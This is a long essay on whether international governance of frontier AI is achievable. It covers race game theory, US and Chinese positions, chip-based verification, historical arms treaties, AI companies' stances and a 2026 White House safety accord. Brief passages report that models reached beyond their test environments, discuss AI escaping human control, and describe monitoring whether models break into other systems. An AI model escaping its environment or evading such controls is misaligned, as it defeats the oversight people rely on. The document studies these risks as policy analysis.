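*The Tragedy of Productivity*, which first appeared in 2025, makes a broad case for pessimism. Dasdan lists five conditions for what the paper calls a structural tragedy:

- many independent actors make the decisions;
- each actor's choices harm the others;
- defecting pays whatever the others do;
- everyone would be better off if all restrained;
- agreements are hard to enforce.

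Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five, and more severely than climate change or nuclear weapons do.

The theorem behind this is narrower than the list suggests. Under the theorem, if defecting always pays and everyone would prefer general restraint, universal defection is the only equilibrium of a game played once. The proof does not depend on enforcement being difficult. Earlier versions of the paper also concluded that the bad outcome would persist, but a November 2026 revision made that a hypothesis. The revision also states that the payoff conditions for AI are "argued, not derived" and that AI may pose an assurance problem.

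The weak point in Dasdan's argument is the claim that a developer always does better by accelerating. Dasdan reasons that a developer can gain a decisive lead if its rivals hold back, and must keep up if they accelerate. Dasdan then argues that everyone would prefer mutual restraint because advanced AI might escape human control, which would ruin winners and losers alike. But a state that accelerates alone runs that risk too. If the risk is large enough, accelerating alone is no longer attractive and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. Both claims can be true only if the risk is large enough to make a mutual race worse than mutual restraint, but small enough that accelerating alone is still worthwhile.

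Dasdan also scores each problem on a "Tragedy Index". AI gets 3,981, while climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs each get 1,000. These scores are less precise than they look, because Dasdan grades each of five conditions from low to extreme, converts the grades to powers of ten and takes their geometric mean. AI's fourfold lead comes from a total difference of three grades across the five conditions. The index also rises with the gains from cooperation, although by the paper's own mathematics larger gains can make cooperation easier to sustain. A problem with a high score can still have a remedy. For example, deposit insurance largely stopped runs by insured depositors, because they no longer gain by withdrawing when others do.

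The comparison with arms control is more persuasive. Dasdan rates AI as less favourable to arms control than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on most of eight dimensions, including verification and the availability of substitutes. The most serious difference is that armies and ordinary businesses use the same models and chips, so a limit on military AI would also restrict economic growth. This is a strong argument against a treaty covering all AI, but a weaker one against a treaty covering only the largest training runs, which need big data centres that other states can see.

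### When fear of losing control changes the game

Several authors reply that the race is an assurance game, in which each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues this from the racers' own assumption that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals might attack to stop the project, and a system able to defeat a superpower's army would be just as dangerous to its maker if it escaped control.

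The more a state stands to win by building, the higher the risk of losing control must be before stopping is better. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calculates this threshold for a state whose rival has stopped. Let W be the value of winning, D the damage from losing control and p the probability of losing control. Building yields (1 − p)W − pD and stopping yields zero, so stopping is better when p is greater than W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk must exceed 10 per cent. If the two are equal in size, it must exceed 50 per cent.

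This formula leaves out the harm from losing the race to a rival, because it compares a state's options when the rival has already stopped. That harm affects how much trust a state needs. Suppose that losing the race is as bad as winning is good, that losing control is nine times as bad, and that two racing states have equal chances. A state that puts the risk of losing control at 11 per cent should stop only if it is about 90 per cent sure that its rival will stop too. At a risk of 20 per cent, it need be only about 44 per cent sure. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification can be imperfect if the shared danger is great enough, but it also shows that a pause would be fragile between states that are only just worried enough to stop.

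Katzke and Futerman illustrate the same point with their own example, in which the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. Holding back would be safer only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building to below 10 per cent.

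Roussel and colleagues reach a somewhat more hopeful result with a model in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race whose outcome is fairly predictable, a mutual pause is stable under their formulas once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state would pause even if the other raced. Between those ratios the states are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call a "trust" world.

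At the same 15 per cent risk, the essay's formula requires a ratio of about 5.7 for a stable pause, mainly because, under that formula, a state that stops gives up the prize. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still win safely later. A temporary pause may therefore be much easier to agree on than a permanent ban.

Roussel and colleagues model only two states, which choose once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. They expect that adding more states would make a pause harder to sustain. A state that is well behind may race while the leader pauses.

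Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reach a compatible but more cautious conclusion. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries tend to accelerate when the gains from being first exceed the perceived risks. When the perceived risks exceed the gains, cooperation becomes more stable, but countries may still race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also considers risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

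All of this depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues think official concern is rising, and cite the Bletchley declaration and the creation of the safety institutes. But since then, summit texts have become softer and the institutes have been renamed, which suggests otherwise. The heads of some AI companies have put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but governments would decide whether to ratify a treaty.

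People may not respond to risk as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. An unsafe move paid more than a safe one and advanced a player one and a half steps instead of one, but it raised that player's chance of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more often when they were behind.

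Those last patterns come from exploratory analysis. The experiment also does not test fear of a shared disaster, because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. Still, it suggests that frightening governments may achieve less than convincing them that their rivals are holding back.

That makes it important to know whether the rival is racing at all. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. But American opponents of a pause point to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan for reaching superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Officials in Washington could easily mistake a company's plan for Chinese government policy, and in an assurance game that error could be enough to start a race that neither government wanted.

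## Weighing why the leading AI states resist

A government at or near the front in AI has at least four practical reasons to refuse a global authority. It may want to keep its lead, or fear that a rival would gain more from the agreement. It may not want inspectors near its secrets, and it may doubt that its legislature would ratify a treaty. American officials also object on principle.

### What American officials have said since 2025

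The American objection has barely changed in over a year. At the UN in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, as Axios (2025) reported. At the Delhi summit the following February, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

In the Delhi speech, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios argued that AI policy must be local because needs differ between countries, and that central control could become a tool of tyranny. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and leaves poorer countries behind. He cited nuclear power as a warning, since he thinks the world abandoned its promise out of fear. Most of these arguments apply to a body that regulates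 how people use AI. They have much less force against a body that only limits the largest training runs, which few countries could attempt.

The United States also resists because it distrusts those who would run such a body. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained of "burdensome regulations" and growing Chinese Communist Party influence in international efforts, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. The administration does want American-written rules to apply abroad, but it would rather set standards in practice by getting other countries to adopt American technology.

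In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to coordinating with other countries on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported. The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

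Yet two days before Trump's speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). By November Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes (*U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

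Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees a mismatch between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. Helberg's distinction explains much of the mismatch. American officials reject standing bodies with power over American companies but accept narrow deals with the one rival that worries them. They have not offered to give up any advantage in those deals. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

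### What China asks for, and what it might let inspectors see

Chinese officials call for global governance of AI and for a say in it. In December 2024 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not decide the rules, and opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (China Daily, 2024). In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Officials are more guarded about military uses. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, described military AI as an irreversible trend, according to a summary by Fudan University (2026). This suggests China would discuss rules for military AI but not a ban.

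Trump claimed in September that China shared his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The difference helps China diplomatically, since it can look like the responsible power without accepting any particular limit. There is also little trust behind the talks. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators suggested Washington wanted them because it feared losing the race, and expected tighter American controls to follow.

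These statements do not specify what inspections China would accept, so the best evidence is what it has accepted for other technologies. China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit chemical plants in every member state. It also lets the IAEA inspect civilian nuclear sites, but as a recognised nuclear-weapon state it chooses which ones to offer. In 2020 it refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, saying its own arsenal was far smaller.

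China seems willing to admit inspectors when everyone faces the same rules and the sites are civilian, and unwilling when inspection would expose a military weakness. If that pattern holds, it might open an agreed list of commercial data centres to inspectors if the United States did the same, but keep military computing closed. It would probably also want a concession for its chip industry. Roytburg describes looser American chip controls as one of Xi's top requests.

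### A lead worth keeping

A leading state might refuse even a fair offer. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth 20, and an agreed share is worth 60. A state with a 70 per cent chance of winning expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 from racing, so it refuses the share. Its rival, with a 30 per cent chance, expects 44 from racing and accepts.

Now suppose the race might end in a catastrophe for both states, and the agreement would prevent it. If the probability of catastrophe is p and its value is C, the favourite expects (1 − p) × 76 + p × C from racing. If C is 0, the favourite prefers the agreement once p is above about 21 per cent (16/76). If the catastrophe is far worse than losing the race, with C at −200, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent (16/276). The underdog accepts the agreement whatever the risk of catastrophe, since even a safe race is worth only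 44 to it.

| | Favourite (70% chance) | Underdog (30% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of a safe race | 76 | 44 |
| Accepts 60 if catastrophe is worth 0 | Above about 21% risk | At any risk |
| Accepts 60 if catastrophe is worth −200 | Above about 6% risk | At any risk |

*The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay published by Just Security, similarly argues that, in general, the companies and governments with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

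These invented numbers illustrate how the risk of catastrophe affects the terms of a deal. Without that risk, the two states together expect 120 from racing, the same total as under an agreement that gives each 60, so the agreement only moves value from the favourite to the underdog. If racing carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe worth 0, it is worth about 68 to the favourite and 40 to the underdog, and an agreement that avoids the risk creates value they can divide. The favourite would still refuse 60, but a split of 72 and 48 would leave both better off. The underdog would refuse an agreement that gave it only 35, and any cap that freezes the present gap risks offering it too little.

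Both states may also think they are more likely to win. If each puts its own chance at 70 per cent, their expected payoffs from a safe race add up to 152, so no division of 120 can satisfy both. Better information about who is ahead could therefore make an agreement easier, although it might also make the real leader more confident in refusing. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) takes American models to be about seven months ahead of China's and thinks states' incentives may depend sensitively on this gap.

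The second reason for refusal, that a rival might gain more, applies even to a deal that benefits both sides. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. In the example, an equal share removes the favourite's expected margin of 32, and a government that expects to fight a war with the other will care about that margin as well as its own total. Which side gains more depends on the restriction. Bessent believes that China's own chips are many years behind. If so, a cap on training compute would reduce the American advantage, while a scheme to track chips might make China's shortage permanent. Negotiators could combine the two, with the leader accepting a cap and the follower accepting tracking. The margin would also matter less if both governments believed that the danger was losing control of AI altogether, because a lead would not help a state that had lost control of its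 AI.

### How much an inspector needs to see

Fear of exposing secrets can prevent an agreement that would benefit both sides. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) note that rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though arms races are expensive and an agreement could often produce the same balance of power for less money. They attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring, which must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could use the information to attack it.

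No agreement is possible if inspectors must see more to catch cheating than a state can safely show them, even when both governments sincerely want a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had reason to fear the UN inspections, because American intelligence used them to eavesdrop on its government, and an inspector who can find a weapons site can also report its coordinates to an air force.

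AI could be an easier or harder case, depending on what the agreement limits. To check a cap on training, an inspector mainly needs to know how many chips a data centre has and how much computing went into each run. The inspector doesn't have to read the model's code or copy its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. But an inspector inside the building may learn how the operator trains its models, or notice a security weakness that would help someone steal them. The data centre may also do work for an intelligence agency. A rule on how armies use AI would be much harder to check, because inspectors might have to examine the weapons.

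Some rivals have nonetheless accepted intrusive inspections. Vaynman's later book links arms control to uncertainty after political change, such as a new leader or social unrest. States that had expected each other to cheat then sometimes take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, while those that already had informal understandings choose lighter monitoring. This gives some hope that more agreements can quickly become possible, though it is hard to plan a treaty around another state's change of leader.

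### What chips could prove without an inspector

Engineers have proposed building verification into AI chips so that inspectors need to see less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that each carry a second processor inside a tamper-resistant casing. This "guarantee processor" could certify facts about the chip's activity, such as that a training run stayed under an agreed cap, without revealing the code, the data or the model. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it would reduce the openness that compliance requires.

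The next difficulty is trusting the hardware. A state might suspect a backdoor, and Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could review an existing open design, or develop a new one together and justify every choice to each other. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and every chip would carry both and lock itself whenever their outputs disagreed. Each bloc could also build the casing for the other's chips, since it would want a casing that the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie suggest that including a duplicate processor might raise the cost of the security measures from perhaps 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

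Someone would still have to monitor the factories, and Aarne and Petrie propose using cameras, resident staff from each bloc and detailed examination of about one finished device in a thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, that sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered chips, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore useful against secret training runs, which need a great many chips. Stealing a model might take only one compromised device, which sampling would almost certainly miss, so Aarne and Petrie add several other safeguards.

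Chip-based verification would move inspectors from data centres to chip factories, which contain fewer of a government's secrets, but it would not remove every reason for suspicion. Both countries already own large numbers of chips without a verification processor, and someone would have to register or retire them. A processor that can block forbidden training might also let a rival switch off a country's AI. Chinese regulators have already raised a similar concern. In July 2025 they summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China, which Nvidia denied. Aarne and Petrie also expect most existing commercial designs to be too insecure for a treaty between rivals.

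### Getting a treaty ratified

In the United States a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban by 51 votes to 48. Senators who oppose a treaty can count on help from any company the treaty would hurt.

A president can avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement, as President Obama did with the Paris climate agreement. But the next president can undo it as easily, and Trump has taken the United States out of that agreement twice. A rival asked to stop a training programme for ten years would reasonably want a commitment that is likely to outlast the president who made it.

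The Senate has accepted inspections on some terms. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, although the treaty lets foreign inspectors into American plants. The law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. These exceptions probably helped win consent, but they also gave other governments an excuse to demand the same exceptions.

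Ratification is a much smaller obstacle in China. The legislature approved the WAICO agreement less than four months after the signing, and it seldom resists the leadership. A Chinese signature is therefore a more reliable sign that ratification will follow than an American one.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study this attempt for lessons about later technologies.

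The plan began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, prepared for the State Department in March 1946 and shaped largely by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The report argued that inspectors could not police national atomic industries, because most of the steps towards a power plant are nearly the same as those towards a bomb. It proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Any government running such a plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could respond in kind. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, and so depended on the Soviet Union's willingness to take part.

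President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, and wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in such cases. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

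Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had within three months, then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto. While the delegates argued, the American navy tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific, and Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. On 30 December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no practical effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

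All the practical reasons for refusal were present in some form. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied, while the Soviet Union would open its territory and give up its own programme at the start. Inspectors looking for uranium would have mapped Soviet industry and so identified targets for American bombers. The West also had a safe majority in the UN, so without a veto the Soviet government would have been bound by its rivals' votes. Truman, for his part, wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm against it.

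Baruch's changes made the plan easier to reject, but the original would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies had already supplied much of the design. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening technology can win official support for schemes that would normally look naive, but that some of this support is tenuous or cynical, and that secrecy may do a good deal of harm. The comparison is discouraging for AI because the negotiators of 1946 had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and AI has caused nothing comparable. AI looks easier in one respect, because the United States and China both already build advanced models and could each give something up, whereas the Soviet Union was trying to break an American monopoly.

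### Two bargains that leading states accepted

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. On the opening day of the conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 American capital ships, some old and some unfinished, if the others made similar cuts. The treaty gave the United States and Britain equal tonnage and Japan three-fifths as much, roughly in line with existing strength. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress did not want to pay for it, so the country was giving up a lead it might never have gained. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1.

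In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the Philippines and Guam, which made a smaller fleet tolerable to Japan. American codebreakers had also read Japan's instructions to its delegates and knew how low a ratio they would accept. The treaty had no inspectors because battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreigners can watch. The treaty worked less well for smaller ships. Navies built more cruisers, which it limited in size but not in number, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the size limit. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty, which ended in 1936.

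The naval treaty's two years' notice was useful because a battleship took longer than that to build. Finke recommends only four months for an agreement limiting AI, since the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to complete. Large data centres are as hard to hide as shipyards, so the treaty is a fair model for limiting hardware, but it is a poor one for limiting improvements in algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

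The UN Charter of 1945 secured the great powers' membership in another way, by giving them a veto. Its enforcement powers are stronger than most treaties', since the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise war, but any of the five permanent members can block their use. Smaller states objected at the founding conference, but the great powers made it clear that there would be no charter without the veto. The US Senate, which had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. Other states accepted a council that cannot act against any of the great powers in order to have all of them as members.

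An AI authority with American and Chinese vetoes might win both countries' membership on similar terms, but it could then restrain every state except the two that matter most for frontier AI. A veto limited to penalties and new rules would weaken the authority less, because neither government could stop inspectors from publishing their findings. The authority would warn of violations and leave the response to individual states, which is close to what the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed.

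### Why a leader might bind itself

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading state can have a selfish reason to accept limits. A state that has just won a great war knows its advantage will shrink. If it uses its power freely, weaker states will resist, and it will have to use much of that power to control them. If it instead commits to institutions that give the others a voice, they have less reason to resist, and rules that favour the leader may outlast its advantage. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which accepted some restraint in NATO and the new economic institutions and got an international order that suited it for decades.

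This is an argument for the United States to negotiate over AI while it is ahead, because it would have more influence over the rules now than after China caught up. It also partly answers the race example, which treats winning as final. If the lead is temporary, a lasting share under the agreement may be worth more to the favourite than a few years in the lead.

The historical comparison is imperfect, however. America's partners after 1945 were mostly allies that depended on its protection, and the Soviet Union, the nearest equivalent to China today, stayed outside both NATO and the economic institutions. American promises also proved rather loose, and a Chinese negotiator could cite two examples. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 without asking the other members of the monetary system, and it invaded Iraq in 2003 without a new Security Council authorisation.

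Ikenberry's argument also depends on the leading state expecting to decline, and AI may encourage the opposite belief. Officials who think that the first country to build superintelligence will stay ahead permanently have no reason to lock in favourable rules beforehand. Bessent's view that Chinese chips are many years behind also favours waiting, although Finke estimates the gap between American and Chinese models at only seven months.

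## Weighing what AI companies want

A handful of companies, most of them American, would have to carry out whatever a global AI authority decided about frontier models. They also have several ways to influence whether their governments create one.

### How a company can block or advance a treaty

Lobbying works best when a company needs to persuade only a few people. Thirty-four senators can block an American treaty, so a company that opposes one does not need to win over the public or even most of Congress. It can also spend money on elections to help legislators who agree with it and worry those who don't.

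Companies know far more than governments about unreleased models, and they largely decide what to share. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer formerly called xAI, thinks officials without deep technical knowledge will struggle to judge whether a model is ready for release. He would give competitors a week or two to examine the model, since they have an incentive to keep each other honest, as Huamani reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Competitors have the expertise, but they also share an interest in keeping testing costs low.

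A company can threaten to leave a country whose AI rules it opposes. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving the United States would be harder, because much of the industry's staff and computing power is there. The threat also weakens as more countries adopt the same rules, which gives a reluctant company a reason to oppose broad membership in an international institution.

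The least visible way for companies to influence regulation is to write the standards. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body to test frontier models, based on the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He expects industry would have to fund it so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power. But the people who design a safety test also decide how hard it is to pass, and an international authority with few engineers of its own might adopt the industry's tests.

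All of these methods can also help a treaty. A company can tell senators that it can afford the rules, or admit inspectors before any law requires it. The chemical company DuPont, for example, came to support the treaty protecting the ozone layer.

### Why some companies want rules

Suppose careful testing costs a company $100 million and prevents accidents that would have cost it $200 million. If testing also delays its product, and a rival that skipped the tests takes $300 million of its business, the company will not test alone. If the law makes both companies test, neither loses customers and each gains $100 million. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns of this commercially driven "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

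A company may also want protection from a rival's accident. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because a second accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies had a milder version of this experience in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The disclosures led to calls for legislation aimed at the whole industry.

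Rules can also keep out new competitors. An audit costing $20 million is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. A compute threshold reduces this problem by exempting small companies that train only small models.

A company can want both profit and safety, so proving that it would profit from a rule does not prove that its safety concerns are false or that the rule is bad.

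### Who wants to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had publicly agreed with him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But the statements that Huamani collected a few days later show that the industry was far from a common position.

| Executive | Company | On slowing down | Who should oversee it |
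|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | In favour | Outside evaluators and governments, eventually including China's |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | In favour of "pacing", but not of stopping | National law and compatible international approaches |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Agrees with Amodei's direction | A standards body, probably funded by industry |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX | In favour | Competitors testing each other's models |
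| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | Many countries and fields, not a few laboratories |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Against a coordinated slowdown | Each company for itself |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Against | The market, with no new laws |

Commercial interest explains some of this. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Meta's models trail those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a slowdown that kept those companies ahead would hurt it. But Musk's models also trail, and he supports slowing down.

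The supporters also mean different things. Altman expects progress to remain rapid, but slower than it could be. OpenAI went furthest towards an international role, promising in its statement to advocate compatible approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". OpenAI was still calling for governments to coordinate, which is weaker than supporting an international body with its own powers.

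However, Amodei's argument depends on an international agreement. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because after that Chinese projects would pull ahead. If Finke's estimate of a seven-month lead is right, American companies could slow down by at most seven months before they needed China's cooperation. According to Fortune (2026), employees at several laboratories had already called on the US government in July to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI, without asking any company to slow down yet.

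### Telling support from delay

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing any specific proposal. A company's general praise for oversight is therefore weak evidence that it would support a particular proposal.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that serve the companies. A company that refuses may be insincere, but this test is unfair to a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which would accept a rule for everyone and would lose customers if it slowed down alone.

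A fairer test is whether a company makes sacrifices that it can make regardless of what its rivals do, such as giving outsiders access, publishing damaging results, and supporting a bill whose text would bind it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", which for Anthropic means offices, badges and company laptops. In June Amodei also proposed letting the government block the deployment of unsafe technology (Leath 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). This is fairly good evidence of sincerity, because such a power would first affect the companies with the most capable models, including his own.

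Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. His objection matters most for plans in which companies set the pace among themselves, and much less for a law that Anthropic supports but does not administer.

Anthropic's record shows that a company's unilateral promise may be worth little. In 2023 it committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. Seven months later Amodei was calling for everyone to slow down together. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic sees the race as an assurance game. But the promise lasted less than three years, and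 Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone else's permission. This is only one case, but a telling one, because Anthropic was among the companies most vocal about the danger.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The idea came from Zuckerberg, who also circulated a draft, according to press reports summarised in *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon were represented at the lunch where the executives agreed the text, but did not sign.

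The one-page accord calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor, should check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

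- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits and has no penalties. Auditors also judge each company against its own internal standards, so they could find that its controls work as intended even if those standards are very low. Audit reports go to the board, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them.

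Executives who had disagreed about slowing down two weeks earlier could all sign the accord because it does not require a slowdown. Still, it commits them to hiring an auditor by a fixed date, which is more than most of the international declarations call for. The Paris Call, for example, lets each signatory decide when outside testing is appropriate.

### A step towards international rules, or a substitute

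Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start", and its text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering doing so. Trump also said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

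Voluntary promises by AI companies can quickly become binding rules. President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023 and then built an executive order on them, according to the White House (2024). The order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. Because it rested on a president's signature, Trump was able to revoke it on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it.

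The accord could also help an international authority indirectly, because it creates demand for the experienced auditors and agreed ways of testing controls that inspections would need. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which other governments could later adopt.

Sacks, by contrast, treated the accord as settling the matter, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Basu describes the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. An American negotiator could now answer a proposal for international inspections by saying that American companies already have auditors.

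That answer would fit Washington's rejection of global governance. It would also fit the declaration from the Delhi summit, which stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. More than eighty countries have endorsed that declaration.

For now the accord looks more like a substitute, at least internationally, since it gives no role to other governments. This could change if Congress made the audits compulsory or if the auditors had to report to a public body. The accord's auditors lack the backing that the nuclear utilities' institute had from a regulator that could shut down a plant.

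### Campaign money and voters

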